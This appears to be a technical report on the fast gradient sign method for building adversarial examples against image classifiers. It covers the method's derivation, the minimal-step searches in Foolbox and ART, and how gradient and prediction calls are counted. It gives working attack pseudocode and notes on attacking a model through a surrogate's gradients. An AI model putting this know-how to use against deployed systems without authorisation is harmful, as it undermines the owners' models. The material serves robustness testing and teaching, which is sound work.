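# The fast gradient sign method and its minimal-perturbation variant: one gradient, many predictions

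## Adversarial examples, gradients and predictions

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is an algorithm for making an image classifier, or a similar machine-learning model, give a wrong answer. It starts from an input that the model classifies correctly and changes every input value by the same small amount, up or down according to the sign of a gradient. If the attack works, the result is an *adversarial example*, an input changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. A variant, minimal-perturbation FGSM, keeps the same pattern of ups and downs but tries many sizes of change, looking for the smallest that alters the prediction. Other attacks recompute the gradient at every step, and some use no gradient. The attacks differ in how small a change they find and how much computation they need.

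*Foolbox* (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017), which presents a software library of attacks, traces the subject to Szegedy and colleagues, who showed in 2013 that changes almost invisible to people can ruin a network's predictions.

### Scores, loss and gradient

A classifier turns an input into a list of scores, one per class, and the class with the highest score is the predicted label. For example, a network that sorts images into cats, dogs and foxes might receive a toy image of three pixels, x = (0.50, 0.40, 0.70), where each value is a brightness between 0 and 1. If the network returns the probabilities 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, the predicted label is "cat". Photographs are classified the same way but have more input values. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, so the number of input values, d, is 150,528.

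The *loss* is a single number that measures how poorly the scores fit the correct label. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability on the correct class. Here the probability on "cat" is 0.70, so the loss is −ln 0.70, or about 0.36. If the probability were only 0.40, the loss would be about 0.92.

The gradient of the loss is a list of partial derivatives, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as one number changes. In training, engineers differentiate the loss with respect to the network's weights, with the images held fixed, and shift the weights to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and differentiates with respect to the input instead, then shifts the input to raise the loss. Suppose this input gradient is (1.5, −2.0, 0.5) for the toy image. Brightening the first pixel by 0.01 then raises the loss by about 0.015, and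 darkening the second by 0.01 raises it by about 0.02.

The change added to the input is the *perturbation*, written δ. For small perturbations the gradient gives a straight-line estimate of the new loss:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ · ∇L(x)

where the dot means "multiply entry by entry and add up". With δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0) the loss rises by about 0.045 + 0.08 = 0.125, to 0.48. That corresponds to a probability of 0.62 on "cat", so the label has not moved. Raising the loss is only a means. The attack succeeds when some other class overtakes the correct one, and a straight-line estimate made at the starting image does not settle exactly where that happens.

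### Measuring a perturbation

This literature often uses two measures of a perturbation's size. The *L-infinity norm* is the largest change to any single input value. The *L2 norm* is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0), the L-infinity norm is 0.04 and the L2 norm is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05.

Which of two perturbations is smaller can depend on the norm. For example, (0.04, 0.04, −0.04) is smaller than (0.06, 0, 0) in L-infinity, 0.04 against 0.06, but larger in L2, 0.069 against 0.06. The gap between the norms can be much larger in high dimensions. Changing each of d values by ε gives an L-infinity norm of ε and an L2 norm of ε√d, and for the photograph √d is about 388. FGSM changes every pixel by the full ε, so its perturbation has the same L-infinity norm as a change of ε to a single pixel but a much larger L2 norm.

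Units also matter, because many image files store brightness from 0 to 255, while Rauber and colleagues divide by that range. One step on the file's scale therefore counts as 1/255, or about 0.004.

### The smallest perturbation that succeeds

Someone testing a model on an image can ask whether any perturbation within a fixed limit, say an L-infinity norm of 0.03, changes the label, or they can ask for the smallest perturbation that changes it. The size of the smallest perturbation determines the answer to the first question for every limit, whereas a "yes" at 0.03 doesn't show whether 0.003 would have been enough.

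Rauber and colleagues built Foolbox around the minimum. They write it as

ρ(x) = min over δ of dist(x, x + δ), subject to x + δ being adversarial

where dist is whichever distance the tester has chosen. The perturbed input must also stay within the valid range, since a pixel cannot be darker than black. What counts as adversarial is a further choice. Foolbox's default is any label other than the original one, but a tester can insist on a particular wrong label, which is usually harder to reach. The average of ρ(x) over many inputs then serves as a measure of the model's robustness, a definition that Rauber and colleagues take from Szegedy's 2013 work.

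They also call finding the true minimum "close to impossible" in practice. If each pixel in a 28 by 28 greyscale image, the format of a handwritten digit, can move by at most one brightness step up or down, there are already 3^784 possible images, or roughly 10^374. One step is the smallest non-zero L-infinity change the file format permits. A tester cannot try all these images, and a network's response to its input is irregular enough that a local search may stop well short of the best answer.

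So attacks give upper bounds on ρ(x). Suppose one of them finds that (0.04, 0.04, −0.04) turns the toy cat into a dog. Then ρ(x) is at most 0.04 in L-infinity, and anyone can confirm it by running the model on the changed image. But a smaller perturbation, such as (0.01, −0.01, 0), might also have worked. A lower bound would require ruling out every smaller perturbation, and an attack tests only some of them. Any error therefore goes in one direction, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. Rauber and colleagues advise running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest perturbation that any of them finds. This gives a tighter bound, but it is still an upper bound, and each extra attack takes more computation.

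### What a gradient costs

The computation consists of two kinds of call to the model. A *prediction call* runs one forward pass, from the pixels of one input through the network to the output, and returns scores or a label. A *gradient call* runs a forward pass and then a backward pass to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.

Backpropagation, the method also used to train neural networks, computes all d entries of the gradient with a small multiple of the computation needed for one prediction, and the multiple does not grow with d. Nudging one pixel at a time and measuring the change in the loss would take d + 1 runs of the model, including one on the original image. That is 150,529 runs for the photograph, and the result is only approximate. *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* (Griewank, 2012) quotes the optimisation researcher Phil Wolfe, who in 1982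 already described it as a common misconception that the gradient takes d + 1 times as much computation, and put the usual ratio at 1.5.

In *Automatic differentiation in machine learning*, Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015) show how a backward pass computes derivatives, using f = ln x₁ + x₁x₂ − sin x₂ at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5. The forward pass computes and stores ln 2 = 0.693, the product 10 and sin 5 = −0.959, then combines them into 11.652. The backward pass starts from this result and computes how fast f changes with each stored value. The rate is 1 for the logarithm and the product, which are added, and −1 for the sine, which is subtracted. Each rate is then multiplied by the derivative of the stored value with respect to the input. For x₁, the logarithm has derivative 1/2 and the product has derivative 5, so ∂f/∂x₁ = 5.5. For x₂, the product has derivative 2 and the sine has derivative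 cos 5 = 0.284, so ∂f/∂x₂ = 2 − 0.284 = 1.716. A single backward pass gives both derivatives, and both reuse the rate at the product.

That reuse reduces the computation needed. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026) gives a general bound for programs made of elementary operations, each with a limited number of arguments. The backward pass visits every link between an operation and one of its arguments exactly once, and does a fixed amount of work there. The number of links is at most a constant times the number of operations, so the whole computation takes at most a constant times the work of the forward pass, and this constant does not depend on the number of inputs.

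Bolte, Boustany and colleagues (2022), in *On the complexity of nonsmooth automatic differentiation*, calculate the constant for networks with ReLU units, which set negative values to zero and pass positive ones through. A multiplication u × v takes one operation in the forward pass. Its derivatives are v and u, which are already in memory, so the backward pass needs one multiplication and one addition for each of the two arguments. The two passes together take five operations, compared with one for a prediction. No other elementary operation in their list has a higher ratio, so computing the gradient takes at most five times as many operations as computing the function. A ReLU has no derivative at zero, but setting a value there by convention doesn't change the bound.

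Other published figures depend on what their authors count. Baur and Strassen (1983), in *The Complexity of Partial Derivatives*, treated functions built from the four arithmetic operations. They proved that computing such a function and all its partial derivatives takes at most three times as many multiplications and divisions as computing the function alone, and at most four times as many operations if every operation counts. (Bolte and colleagues credit them with a factor of five, but the theorem gives four.) Griewank (1989), in *On Automatic Differentiation*, gave five as the upper limit for any gradient. Baydin and colleagues put the factor below six and typically between two and three. In timings on one function from physics, they measured a factor of about two, with no upward trend between 8 and 50 variables. The textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives "often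 about 4 to 5".

The lower end looks more realistic for neural networks. The research group Epoch AI finds that a backward pass in training usually takes about twice the arithmetic of a forward pass. Half of that work computes derivatives with respect to the weights, which an attacker does not need. Software that skips them should be able to compute an input gradient with one forward pass and a backward pass of similar size, or about the arithmetic of two predictions. Running time also depends on hardware and code.

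The backward pass takes little computation, but it has two limitations. It needs the intermediate values from the forward pass, so memory use grows with the number of operations. The bound on computation also covers only the gradient of a single number, such as the loss. Griewank stresses that no equally efficient method exists for the derivatives of many outputs at once. An attack that uses a separate gradient for each score of a 1,000-class model may therefore need 1,000 backward passes.

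### Levels of access and how to count calls

Not every attacker can make gradient calls. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, divide attacks on a trained model's inputs by what the attacker gets to see:

| Access | Type of attack | Calls available |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients (white-box) | Gradient-based | Gradient calls, and prediction calls that return scores |
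| Scores only | Score-based | Prediction calls that return scores |
| Labels only | Decision-based | Prediction calls that return a label |

White-box access means knowing the model's architecture and weights, which a backward pass requires. Score-based and decision-based attacks are both *gradient-free*, but an attacker learns much more from a score than from a label. Suppose a small change lowers the score for "cat" from 0.70 to 0.69. An attacker who sees scores learns that the change helped, while one who sees only labels gets "cat" both times and learns only that the image has not crossed the decision boundary. Scores also allow the pixel-by-pixel estimate of the gradient with d + 1 predictions, though Rauber and colleagues recommend their attack of that kind only for small inputs.

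The difficulty of obtaining a gradient or a prediction depends on who owns the model. Researchers testing their own network need only computing time. For an outsider, Eykholt and colleagues argue, white-box access is a very strong assumption that often implies a larger security failure, and long runs of queries to someone else's system are conspicuous. Counting one gradient as equivalent to two or five predictions is therefore irrelevant to an attacker who cannot obtain gradients.

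It is therefore useful to report gradient calls and prediction calls separately. A gradient call includes its own forward pass, which does not also count as a prediction call. An attack that computes one gradient and then tests ten perturbed images makes one gradient call and ten prediction calls, or eleven forward passes and one backward pass. If each gradient call requires the same computation as two to five predictions, this attack requires the same computation as 12 to 15 predictions. An attack that computes ten gradients and checks its result once requires the same computation as 21 to 51 predictions. Calls are counted per input, so a batch of 100 images counts as 100 calls, however fast the hardware processes it.

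## The original method of 2014: one gradient and one fixed step

Szegedy and colleagues found their adversarial examples in 2013 with L-BFGS, a numerical optimiser that needed too much computation for large experiments. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single formula:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

Here y is the label, and the sign function turns each entry of the gradient into +1 if it is positive, −1 if it is negative and 0 if it is zero. The attacker picks the step size ε beforehand, which is why this report calls the original attack fixed-step FGSM. The attack takes one gradient call, plus one prediction call to check whether the label has changed.

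### Deriving the formula

The derivation starts from the straight-line estimate L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ · g, where g is the gradient of L at the original image x. L(x) is fixed, so the attacker wants the δ that makes δ · g as large as possible without changing any pixel by more than ε.

Written out, δ · g is δ₁g₁ + δ₂g₂ + … + δ_d g_d. An L-infinity limit lets each δᵢ take any value between −ε and ε, whatever the others do, so the attacker can maximise each term separately. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = ε. If it is negative, the best choice is δᵢ = −ε. Either way the term equals ε|gᵢ|, and the sum is

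ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_d|) = ε‖g‖₁

where ‖g‖₁, the *L1 norm*, is the sum of the absolute values. Chan (2020), in *Lecture 35 Max-Loss Attacks and Regularized Attacks*, gets the same answer from Hölder's inequality, by which δ · g can never exceed the L-infinity norm of δ times the L1 norm of g. The sign vector reaches that bound.

The toy image from the previous section had the gradient (1.5, −2.0, 0.5), whose L1 norm is 4. With ε = 0.04, the attack adds (0.04, −0.04, 0.04), and the estimated loss rises by 0.04 × 4 = 0.16. The perturbation (0.03, −0.04, 0) has the same L-infinity norm but raises the estimated loss by 0.125. The third pixel has the smallest derivative in magnitude but still moves by the full 0.04, because moving it doesn't increase the perturbation's L-infinity norm.

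An L2 limit changes the answer, since every change now uses up part of a shared budget. The best perturbation points along the gradient itself, scaled to length ε:

δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂

and the estimated gain is ε‖g‖₂. For the toy gradient, ‖g‖₂ is about 2.55. A budget of 0.05 gives (0.029, −0.039, 0.010) and a gain of about 0.127. A sign vector of the same Euclidean length changes each pixel by 0.029 and gains only 0.115. This version goes by several names, among them "fast gradient method", and software libraries often offer it under the name FGSM although it takes no signs.

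Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, treat the difference between the two directions as a defect of the sign step. They calculate the angle θ between the gradient and its sign vector from

cos θ = ‖g‖₁ / (√d · ‖g‖₂)

when no entry is zero. For the toy gradient the angle is 25 degrees. It disappears only if all the entries have the same magnitude. But for a single step under an L-infinity limit, no permitted perturbation raises the straight-line estimate more than the sign vector does, however wide the angle. The objection has more force against attacks that take many small steps, because the early steps do not use up the limit. Cheng and colleagues tested their correction mainly in attacks of that kind, aimed at models other than the one that supplied the gradients, and report improvements of up to 27.5%.

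### Clipping, targets and labels

The formula can move pixels outside the valid range of 0 to 1. A pixel at 0.98 with a positive gradient and ε = 0.05 would move to 1.03, so implementations *clip* the result, setting anything above 1 to 1 and anything below 0 to 0. The clipped image is still the best choice within the limits set by ε and the pixel range, because every pixel moves as far as it can in the direction that raises the estimate. But the gain falls below ε‖g‖₁, and the loss can be large on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels. Most of its pixels are close to 0 or 1, and a black pixel that the formula would darken doesn't change.

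Many networks also rescale their inputs, which affects what ε means. Inkawhich's (2018) PyTorch tutorial, *Adversarial Example Generation*, undoes the rescaling, adds ε times the gradient's sign, clips the result to the range 0 to 1 and rescales it for the network, so ε is in ordinary brightness units. The gradient's signs are the same on both scales because the rescaling only subtracts a constant and divides by a positive number.

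An attacker who wants a particular wrong label t computes the loss for that label and steps downhill:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇L(x, t))

For the toy image and the target "dog", the starting loss is −ln 0.20, or 1.61, and the step is meant to reduce it. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used the class with the lowest predicted probability as the target. They attacked an Inception v3 network trained without defences on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A step of 2 on the 0-to-255 scale reduced the network's accuracy from 78.4% to 30.8%. The drop includes all wrong answers, whether or not the network predicted the target.

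The untargeted formula does not specify which label y is. Goodfellow and colleagues used the true label, whereas Kurakin and colleagues recommend the label that the model predicts. The choice makes no difference on an image that the model classifies correctly. On an image that it misclassifies, using the true label adds information to the perturbation, and a model trained on FGSM examples can learn to infer the true label from it. Kurakin and colleagues call this *label leaking*. One of their networks scored 76.6% on clean images and 88.7% on images attacked with a step of 8, so the perturbation must have corrected at least half of its mistakes. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a software library that Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018) describe in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, uses the predicted label by default. Inkawhich's tutorial avoids the issue by skipping every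 image that the network misclassifies before the attack.

### Why many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the formula as part of their argument that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too linear. Researchers had suspected that the cause was the networks' extreme non-linearity.

Their argument begins with a linear classifier, which computes a score w · x + b from a list of weights w and a constant b. Adding a perturbation η changes the score by w · η. By the reasoning above, the largest change within an L-infinity limit of ε comes from η = ε · sign(w) and equals ε‖w‖₁. If the n weights have an average magnitude of m, this is

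εmn

The L-infinity norm of the perturbation stays at ε however many inputs there are, but its effect on the score can grow in proportion to n. Suppose m is 0.01 and ε is 1/255, one brightness step. The score then moves by about 0.03 for an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels, and by up to 5.9 for a photograph with 150,528 input values. In a two-class model that uses the logistic function to convert scores into probabilities, a change of 5.9 can lower the probability of the correct class from 95% to 5%, even though no pixel value has changed by more than the smallest step the file format can store.

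Random noise of the same size changes the score much less, because its contributions mostly cancel. If each input value of the photograph moved up or down by 1/255 at random, and all the weights had magnitude 0.01, the score would typically change by εm√n, or about 0.015. The sign attack changes it 388 times as much.

The growth with n depends on m staying fixed. Suppose we double the resolution of an image in both directions, so that every pixel becomes four identical pixels, and give each one a quarter of the original pixel's weight. Then n quadruples and m falls to a quarter, so εmn and the original score don't change. A linear model with many inputs is therefore fragile only if its score is also small compared with ‖w‖₁.

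Deep networks are nonlinear, but Goodfellow and colleagues point out that engineers design them to behave fairly linearly because this makes them easier to train. A ReLU unit, for example, is linear on each side of zero. A *maxout* unit outputs the largest of several linear functions, so it is also made of linear pieces. If such networks are linear enough, a perturbation that works best against a linear model should also damage them.

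They tested this on a maxout network with an image of a handwritten 4. They computed the sign direction, moved the image along it by many different values of ε, and plotted the score of each of the ten digits. The scores followed connected straight segments. The wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε, so an attacker moving this image in the right direction did not need to hit a precise distance. A plot for one image is weak evidence about networks in general. The minimal-perturbation variant also uses one direction and many predictions, but its purpose is to find the smallest step that works, while the purpose here was to draw the curves.

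### A linear model needs no search

For logistic regression, a simple two-class model, the attack finds the highest loss possible within the limit. Let z = w · x + b be the score, and let y be +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−yz)), which rises as yz falls, so it is highest where yz is lowest. The gradient of the loss is a positive number times −yw. Since yz is a linear function of the pixels, a step to the limit along the sign of this gradient reaches the lowest yz. The loss is curved, but the curvature doesn't affect the direction of the step.

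Take a classifier of three-pixel images with w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −0.8, which answers "cat" when the score is positive and "dog" when it is negative. For x = (0.6, 0.2, 0.4) the score is

1.2 − 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.8 = 0.4

and the answer is "cat". To lower the score, the attacker darkens the pixels with positive weights and brightens the one with a negative weight, so the direction is (−1, +1, −1). Each unit of step size lowers the score by ‖w‖₁ = 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5. The score reaches zero at

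ε* = 0.4 / 3.5 ≈ 0.114

This is the *threshold step*, the smallest step size at which the prediction changes along the direction. (Strictly, the score is exactly zero there, and any slightly larger step makes it negative.)

| Step size | Perturbed image | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.60, 0.20, 0.40) | 0.400 | cat |
| 0.05 | (0.55, 0.25, 0.35) | 0.225 | cat |
| 0.10 | (0.50, 0.30, 0.30) | 0.050 | cat |
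| 0.12 | (0.48, 0.32, 0.28) | −0.020 | dog |
| 0.25 | (0.35, 0.45, 0.15) | −0.475 | dog |

Chan (2020), in *Lecture 34 Min-Distance Attacks*, proves that no other direction gives a smaller L-infinity norm. By Hölder's inequality, a perturbation that cancels a score of 0.4 must have an L-infinity norm of at least 0.4/‖w‖₁, and the sign direction achieves exactly this, so 0.114 is the true minimum ρ(x) and not just an upper bound. The smallest L2 perturbation runs along w and has length 0.4/‖w‖₂, or about 0.175, with pixel changes of (−0.152, 0.076, −0.038). It is shorter than the sign perturbation, whose Euclidean length is 0.198, but its largest pixel change exceeds 0.114.

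One gradient call provides everything this calculation needs. The forward pass gives the score, and the backward pass gives the weights, up to a factor that follows from the score. The attacker then finds the step size with one division, without testing any candidates, provided that no pixel reaches 0 or 1 along the way. In a deep network, the gradient can change as the image changes, so the division gives only a guess, which the attacker must check by running the network on the perturbed image.

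### The results of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues applied the attack to several kinds of model. Besides MNIST they used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The last column below gives each model's average confidence in its answers, where the paper reports it.

| Model | Images | Step size | Error under attack | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s only | 0.25 | 99% | – |
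| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Twelve maxout networks combined | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | – |
| Radial basis function network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Without an attack, logistic regression confused 3s and 7s in 1.6% of cases. The shallow softmax classifier extends logistic regression to ten digits by giving each digit its own weights. The attack is no longer exact for this classifier, because a single perturbation usually cannot align with all ten sets of weights. It still succeeded on almost every image. The attack failed slightly more often on the maxout network, but that network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%.

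The radial basis function network has units that respond only near particular points in the space of images, so its scores do not keep growing along a straight line. It still got more than half of the attacked digits wrong, but with almost no confidence, compared with an average confidence of 60.6% on clean images. This fits the linear explanation, at least as an account of why the other models made their mistakes with such high confidence. Combining twelve networks gave little protection against an attack on the whole group, and the group's error was 87.9% when the attack targeted only one member.

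The MNIST and CIFAR-10 step sizes are on different scales. On MNIST, 0.25 is a quarter of the full brightness range. Goodfellow and colleagues justify such a large step by noting that each pixel essentially records ink or no ink, and that people can easily read the perturbed digits. On CIFAR-10, the 0.1 applies to preprocessed images whose values have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it is about a fifth of a standard deviation, not a tenth of the brightness range.

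The best-known example of the method is a single photograph of a panda, which GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, had labelled correctly. The attack used a step of 0.007, which corresponds to one brightness level in an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet converts the pixels to real numbers. The change was too small to see, but GoogLeNet labelled the altered picture a gibbon. This example shows that such a small step can change the label, but not how often it does.

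Two years later, Kurakin and colleagues tested fixed-step FGSM on ImageNet and found error rates of about 63% to 69% with steps from 2 to 32 on the 0-to-255 scale. Making the step sixteen times larger raised the error rate by only about six percentage points, far less than a proportional increase. Their networks already misclassified more than 20% of clean images, so the attack accounted for only part of the total error.

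These figures come from networks of the mid-2010s that had not been trained to resist attack, and they are a poor guide to what one gradient step does to a current model.

### What a fixed step leaves unknown

In the three-pixel example, a tester who tried only ε = 0.25 would see the attack succeed but not learn that 0.12 was enough. The softmax classifier's 99.9% error likewise does not show its typical threshold step, which could have been 0.24 or 0.02. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) says that FGSM was designed to be fast, not to produce minimal perturbations.

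Inkawhich's tutorial shows how much one step size can hide. It attacks a small convolutional network on the 10,000 MNIST test digits at seven values of ε:

| Step size | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98.73% |
| 0.05 | 96.30% |
| 0.10 | 90.59% |
| 0.15 | 77.93% |
| 0.20 | 55.79% |
| 0.25 | 32.54% |
| 0.30 | 16.54% |

With a step of 0.25, the attack changes the answer on 6,619 of the 9,873 digits that the network originally got right. With a step of 0.20, it changes 4,294. If those digits stay wrong as the step grows, about two thirds of the successes at 0.25 used a larger step than they needed. At 0.10, the network withstands the attack on nine digits in ten, so testing only at that step would make it seem much more robust.

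The tutorial also recomputes the gradient for every correctly classified digit at each step size, for a total of 69,111 gradient calls. This is unnecessary because the gradient at the original image does not depend on ε. Computing it once per digit would take 9,873 gradient calls and give the same seven accuracies in the table, with the same number of predictions on perturbed images.

A failure at a fixed step is equally hard to interpret. The direction may be poor, or the step may be too short or even too long. Chan's lecture on minimum-distance attacks illustrates how an image can cross into another class, come out on the far side and return to its original class. Bigger steps do not always do more damage. Under Kurakin and colleagues' least-likely-class attack, the undefended network scored 27.2% at a step of 8 and 29.5% at a step of 16, so a failure at 16 does not rule out a success at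 8. Trying several steps along the sign direction resolves this uncertainty for that direction, but *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that a smaller perturbation may exist in another direction.

### The method in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still run FGSM routinely, mostly as a first test or as one component among several. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) describes it as a light, easily interpreted baseline that suits teaching and benchmarks such as MNIST, and treats projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeats small gradient steps within a fixed limit, as the stronger reference. Withstanding FGSM alone is only weak evidence of robustness, so researchers usually test serious claims with AutoAttack, a fixed set of several attacks. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) identifies AutoAttack as the standard on the public leaderboard RobustBench.

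FGSM requires little computation, so it is still used where an evaluation must run many times. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) has AI agents audit medical models and uses FGSM as the main gradient-based check because it takes little more than one gradient call. The result is one part of a broader security score.

Saving computation matters even more in training, where a developer may generate a new adversarial example for every image at every pass through the data. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) compares methods that try to match training on PGD examples with far less computation, many of which use a single gradient step. Models trained on plain FGSM examples can suddenly lose their resistance to stronger attacks. Partly for this reason, current variants start from a random point near the image or, as *SORA* (2026) describes, adjust the step size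 during training.

Some researchers now evaluate attacks at many step sizes instead of one. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) criticises success rates at one ε for measuring only a single point, and describes the alternative, a curve of accuracy against perturbation size. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) takes this approach with FGSM, running it on MNIST at every step size from 0 to 0.4 in intervals of 0.01, and on CIFAR-10 at 35 values between 0 and 0.067, alongside PGD and an attack that minimises the L2 norm. An implementation that stores the sign vector can cover the 40 non-zero MNIST steps with one gradient call and 40 prediction calls per image, and locate the first success to within 0.01.

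## The search for the smallest successful step in Foolbox and ART

ART offers minimal-perturbation FGSM, which searches for the smallest successful step along the gradient's sign, as an option alongside the fixed-step method. In early versions of Foolbox, a user who asked for FGSM got this search by default.

### Why the gradient does not give the distance

As the step size ε grows, the image moves along the path clip(x + εs), where s is the sign vector, so the attacker only has to choose ε. The *margin* is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any wrong class, and the label changes where the margin falls below zero.

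For the three-pixel cat-and-dog classifier in the previous section, the margin was 0.4 − 3.5ε, and one division gave the threshold step of 0.114. A gradient call on a two-class network also gives a starting margin and a slope, but the slope holds only at the original image. Here are four margins that all start at 0.4 with a slope of −3.5:

| Margin along the direction | Label first changes at |
|---|---|
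| 0.4 − 3.5ε − 7ε² | 0.096 |
| 0.4 − 3.5ε | 0.114 |
| 0.4 − 3.5ε + 7ε² | 0.177 |
| 0.4 − 3.5ε + 8ε² | never |

An attacker who has only the score and gradient at ε = 0 cannot tell these apart. Second derivatives would distinguish them, but they are of little use on a ReLU network, which is piecewise linear. Its curvature is zero at almost every point, even though its slope changes whenever a unit switches on or off further along the path.

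Clipping also bends the path. In the three-pixel example, the third pixel reaches 0 at ε = 0.4 and stays there, so the slope changes from −3.5 to −3.0 even though the classifier is linear.

Each prediction call shows whether one particular step succeeds, so the search makes one gradient call to choose the direction and a series of prediction calls to find the distance.

### The two algorithms

Nicolae and colleagues give ART's search two parameters, an increment and a cap. In pseudocode:

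```
s = sign(gradient of L(x, y))        # 1 gradient call
k = 1
while k * eps_step <= eps_max:
    x' = clip(x + k * eps_step * s)
    if predict(x') != y:             # 1 prediction call
        return x'
    k = k + 1
return failure
```

Here y is the label the model gives the original image. The search also works with the targeted step, but then the test is whether the model predicts the chosen label.

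The names differ slightly in the code. In the excerpts on Snyk's code examples page, *art.attacks.fast gradient.FastGradientMethod*, a flag called `minimal` turns the search on, and an argument called `eps` takes the place of `eps_max`. `eps` is the largest step the search may try when the flag is on, and the size of the only step when it is off.

The pseudocode computes the gradient outside the loop. Nicolae and colleagues describe the search as the standard attack performed at one strength after another. They say that FGSM in general needs a single gradient evaluation, but they do not state that the whole series shares one gradient. Sharing the gradient reduces computation without changing the result.

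Captum, a library for analysing PyTorch models, includes a general search for the smallest parameter value at which an attack succeeds. The search works with any attack that has an adjustable parameter, and it reruns the whole attack for each value it tries. If the attack is FGSM and first succeeds at the twelfth step, the search makes 12 gradient calls and 12 prediction calls. If one gradient takes as much computation as two to five predictions, the total is equivalent to 36 to 72 predictions, compared with 14 to 17 when the gradient is stored. A user can avoid the repeated gradient calls by computing s first and giving Captum a function that only adds εs and clips the result.

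For Foolbox, Rauber and colleagues state plainly that the attack computes the gradient once and then looks for the smallest step that succeeds. Foolbox's *Gradient-based attacks*, the documentation for version 2.3, gives the defaults: 1,000 step sizes between 0 and a maximum of 1. With evenly spaced steps and pixel values from 0 to 1, the search is:

```
s = sign(gradient of L(x, y))        # 1 gradient call
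for i = 1, 2, ..., 1000:
    e = i / 1000
    x' = clip(x + e * s)
    if predict(x') != y:             # 1 prediction call
        return x'
return failure
```

In Foolbox, the user sets the number of steps and the maximum step size, or supplies a list of step sizes. ART with an increment of 0.001 and a cap of 1 would test the same step sizes as Foolbox with 1,000 steps and a maximum of 1.

The relative error can be large when the search succeeds early. If the first step, 0.001, changes the label, the threshold step lies between 0 and 0.001. If the threshold is 0.0002, the search has overestimated it fivefold. A second pass of 20 finer steps would take at most 20 more predictions and reduce the error to less than 0.00005. Foolbox's documentation describes only the single rising pass, so it is unclear whether the code adds a finer one after an early success. A tester who needs an exact count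 of predictions can supply a list of steps and count the forward passes while the attack runs.

A maximum of 1 is also very large. At ε = 1, every pixel with a positive derivative becomes 1 and every pixel with a negative derivative becomes 0, so nothing of the original image remains except where the derivative is exactly zero. A change of label at that point is little evidence about robustness, because the image is no longer a slightly changed version of the original. A high success rate for this search therefore means little without the sizes of the perturbations. A tester who wants only small perturbations can lower the maximum.

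The gradient and the predictions can come from different models. Foolbox includes a wrapper that combines the predictions of one model with the gradient of another, and Rauber and colleagues suggest it for models that have no usable gradient. Someone without access to the target's gradient could compute s on their own network and test the steps on the target. This takes one prediction call per step and no gradient calls to the target, but a direction computed on another network may need a larger step or fail.

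### Counting the calls

The three-pixel classifier has a threshold step of about 0.1143. A search in increments of 0.01 fails eleven times before succeeding at 0.12, while a search in increments of 0.001 succeeds on the 115th attempt, at 0.115.

Bisection needs fewer predictions. It starts with an interval whose lower end fails and whose upper end succeeds, tests the midpoint, and keeps the half whose ends still differ. On the interval from 0 to 1 it proceeds like this:

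| Step tested | Answer | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | dog | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.25 | dog | 0 to 0.25 |
| 0.125 | dog | 0 to 0.125 |
| 0.0625 | cat | 0.0625 to 0.125 |
| 0.0938 | cat | 0.0938 to 0.125 |
| 0.1094 | cat | 0.1094 to 0.125 |
| 0.1172 | dog | 0.1094 to 0.1172 |

After seven predictions the interval is less than 0.01 wide, and the search returns its upper end, 0.117. Three more predictions narrow it to less than 0.001. The attacker needs one extra prediction at the start if they don't already know that a step of 1 succeeds.

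In general, let h be the spacing of the grid and ε* the threshold step. If the grid search succeeds, it takes

⌈ε*/h⌉ predictions

where the brackets mean "round up", and the step it returns exceeds ε* by less than h. If it fails, it has tested every candidate up to the cap, which is ⌊ε_max/h⌋ predictions, rounded down. Bisection on an interval of length R, down to a width of w, takes

⌈log₂(R/w)⌉ predictions

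plus one if it must check the upper end. Both searches make one gradient call. Halving the error roughly doubles the number of predictions on the grid and adds one to the bisection.

On the coarse grid, the single gradient takes as much work as two to five predictions, alongside the twelve that the search makes. On the fine grid, the gradient is about 2% to 4% of the total work. The best first step in speeding up Foolbox's default search is therefore to reduce the number of predictions.

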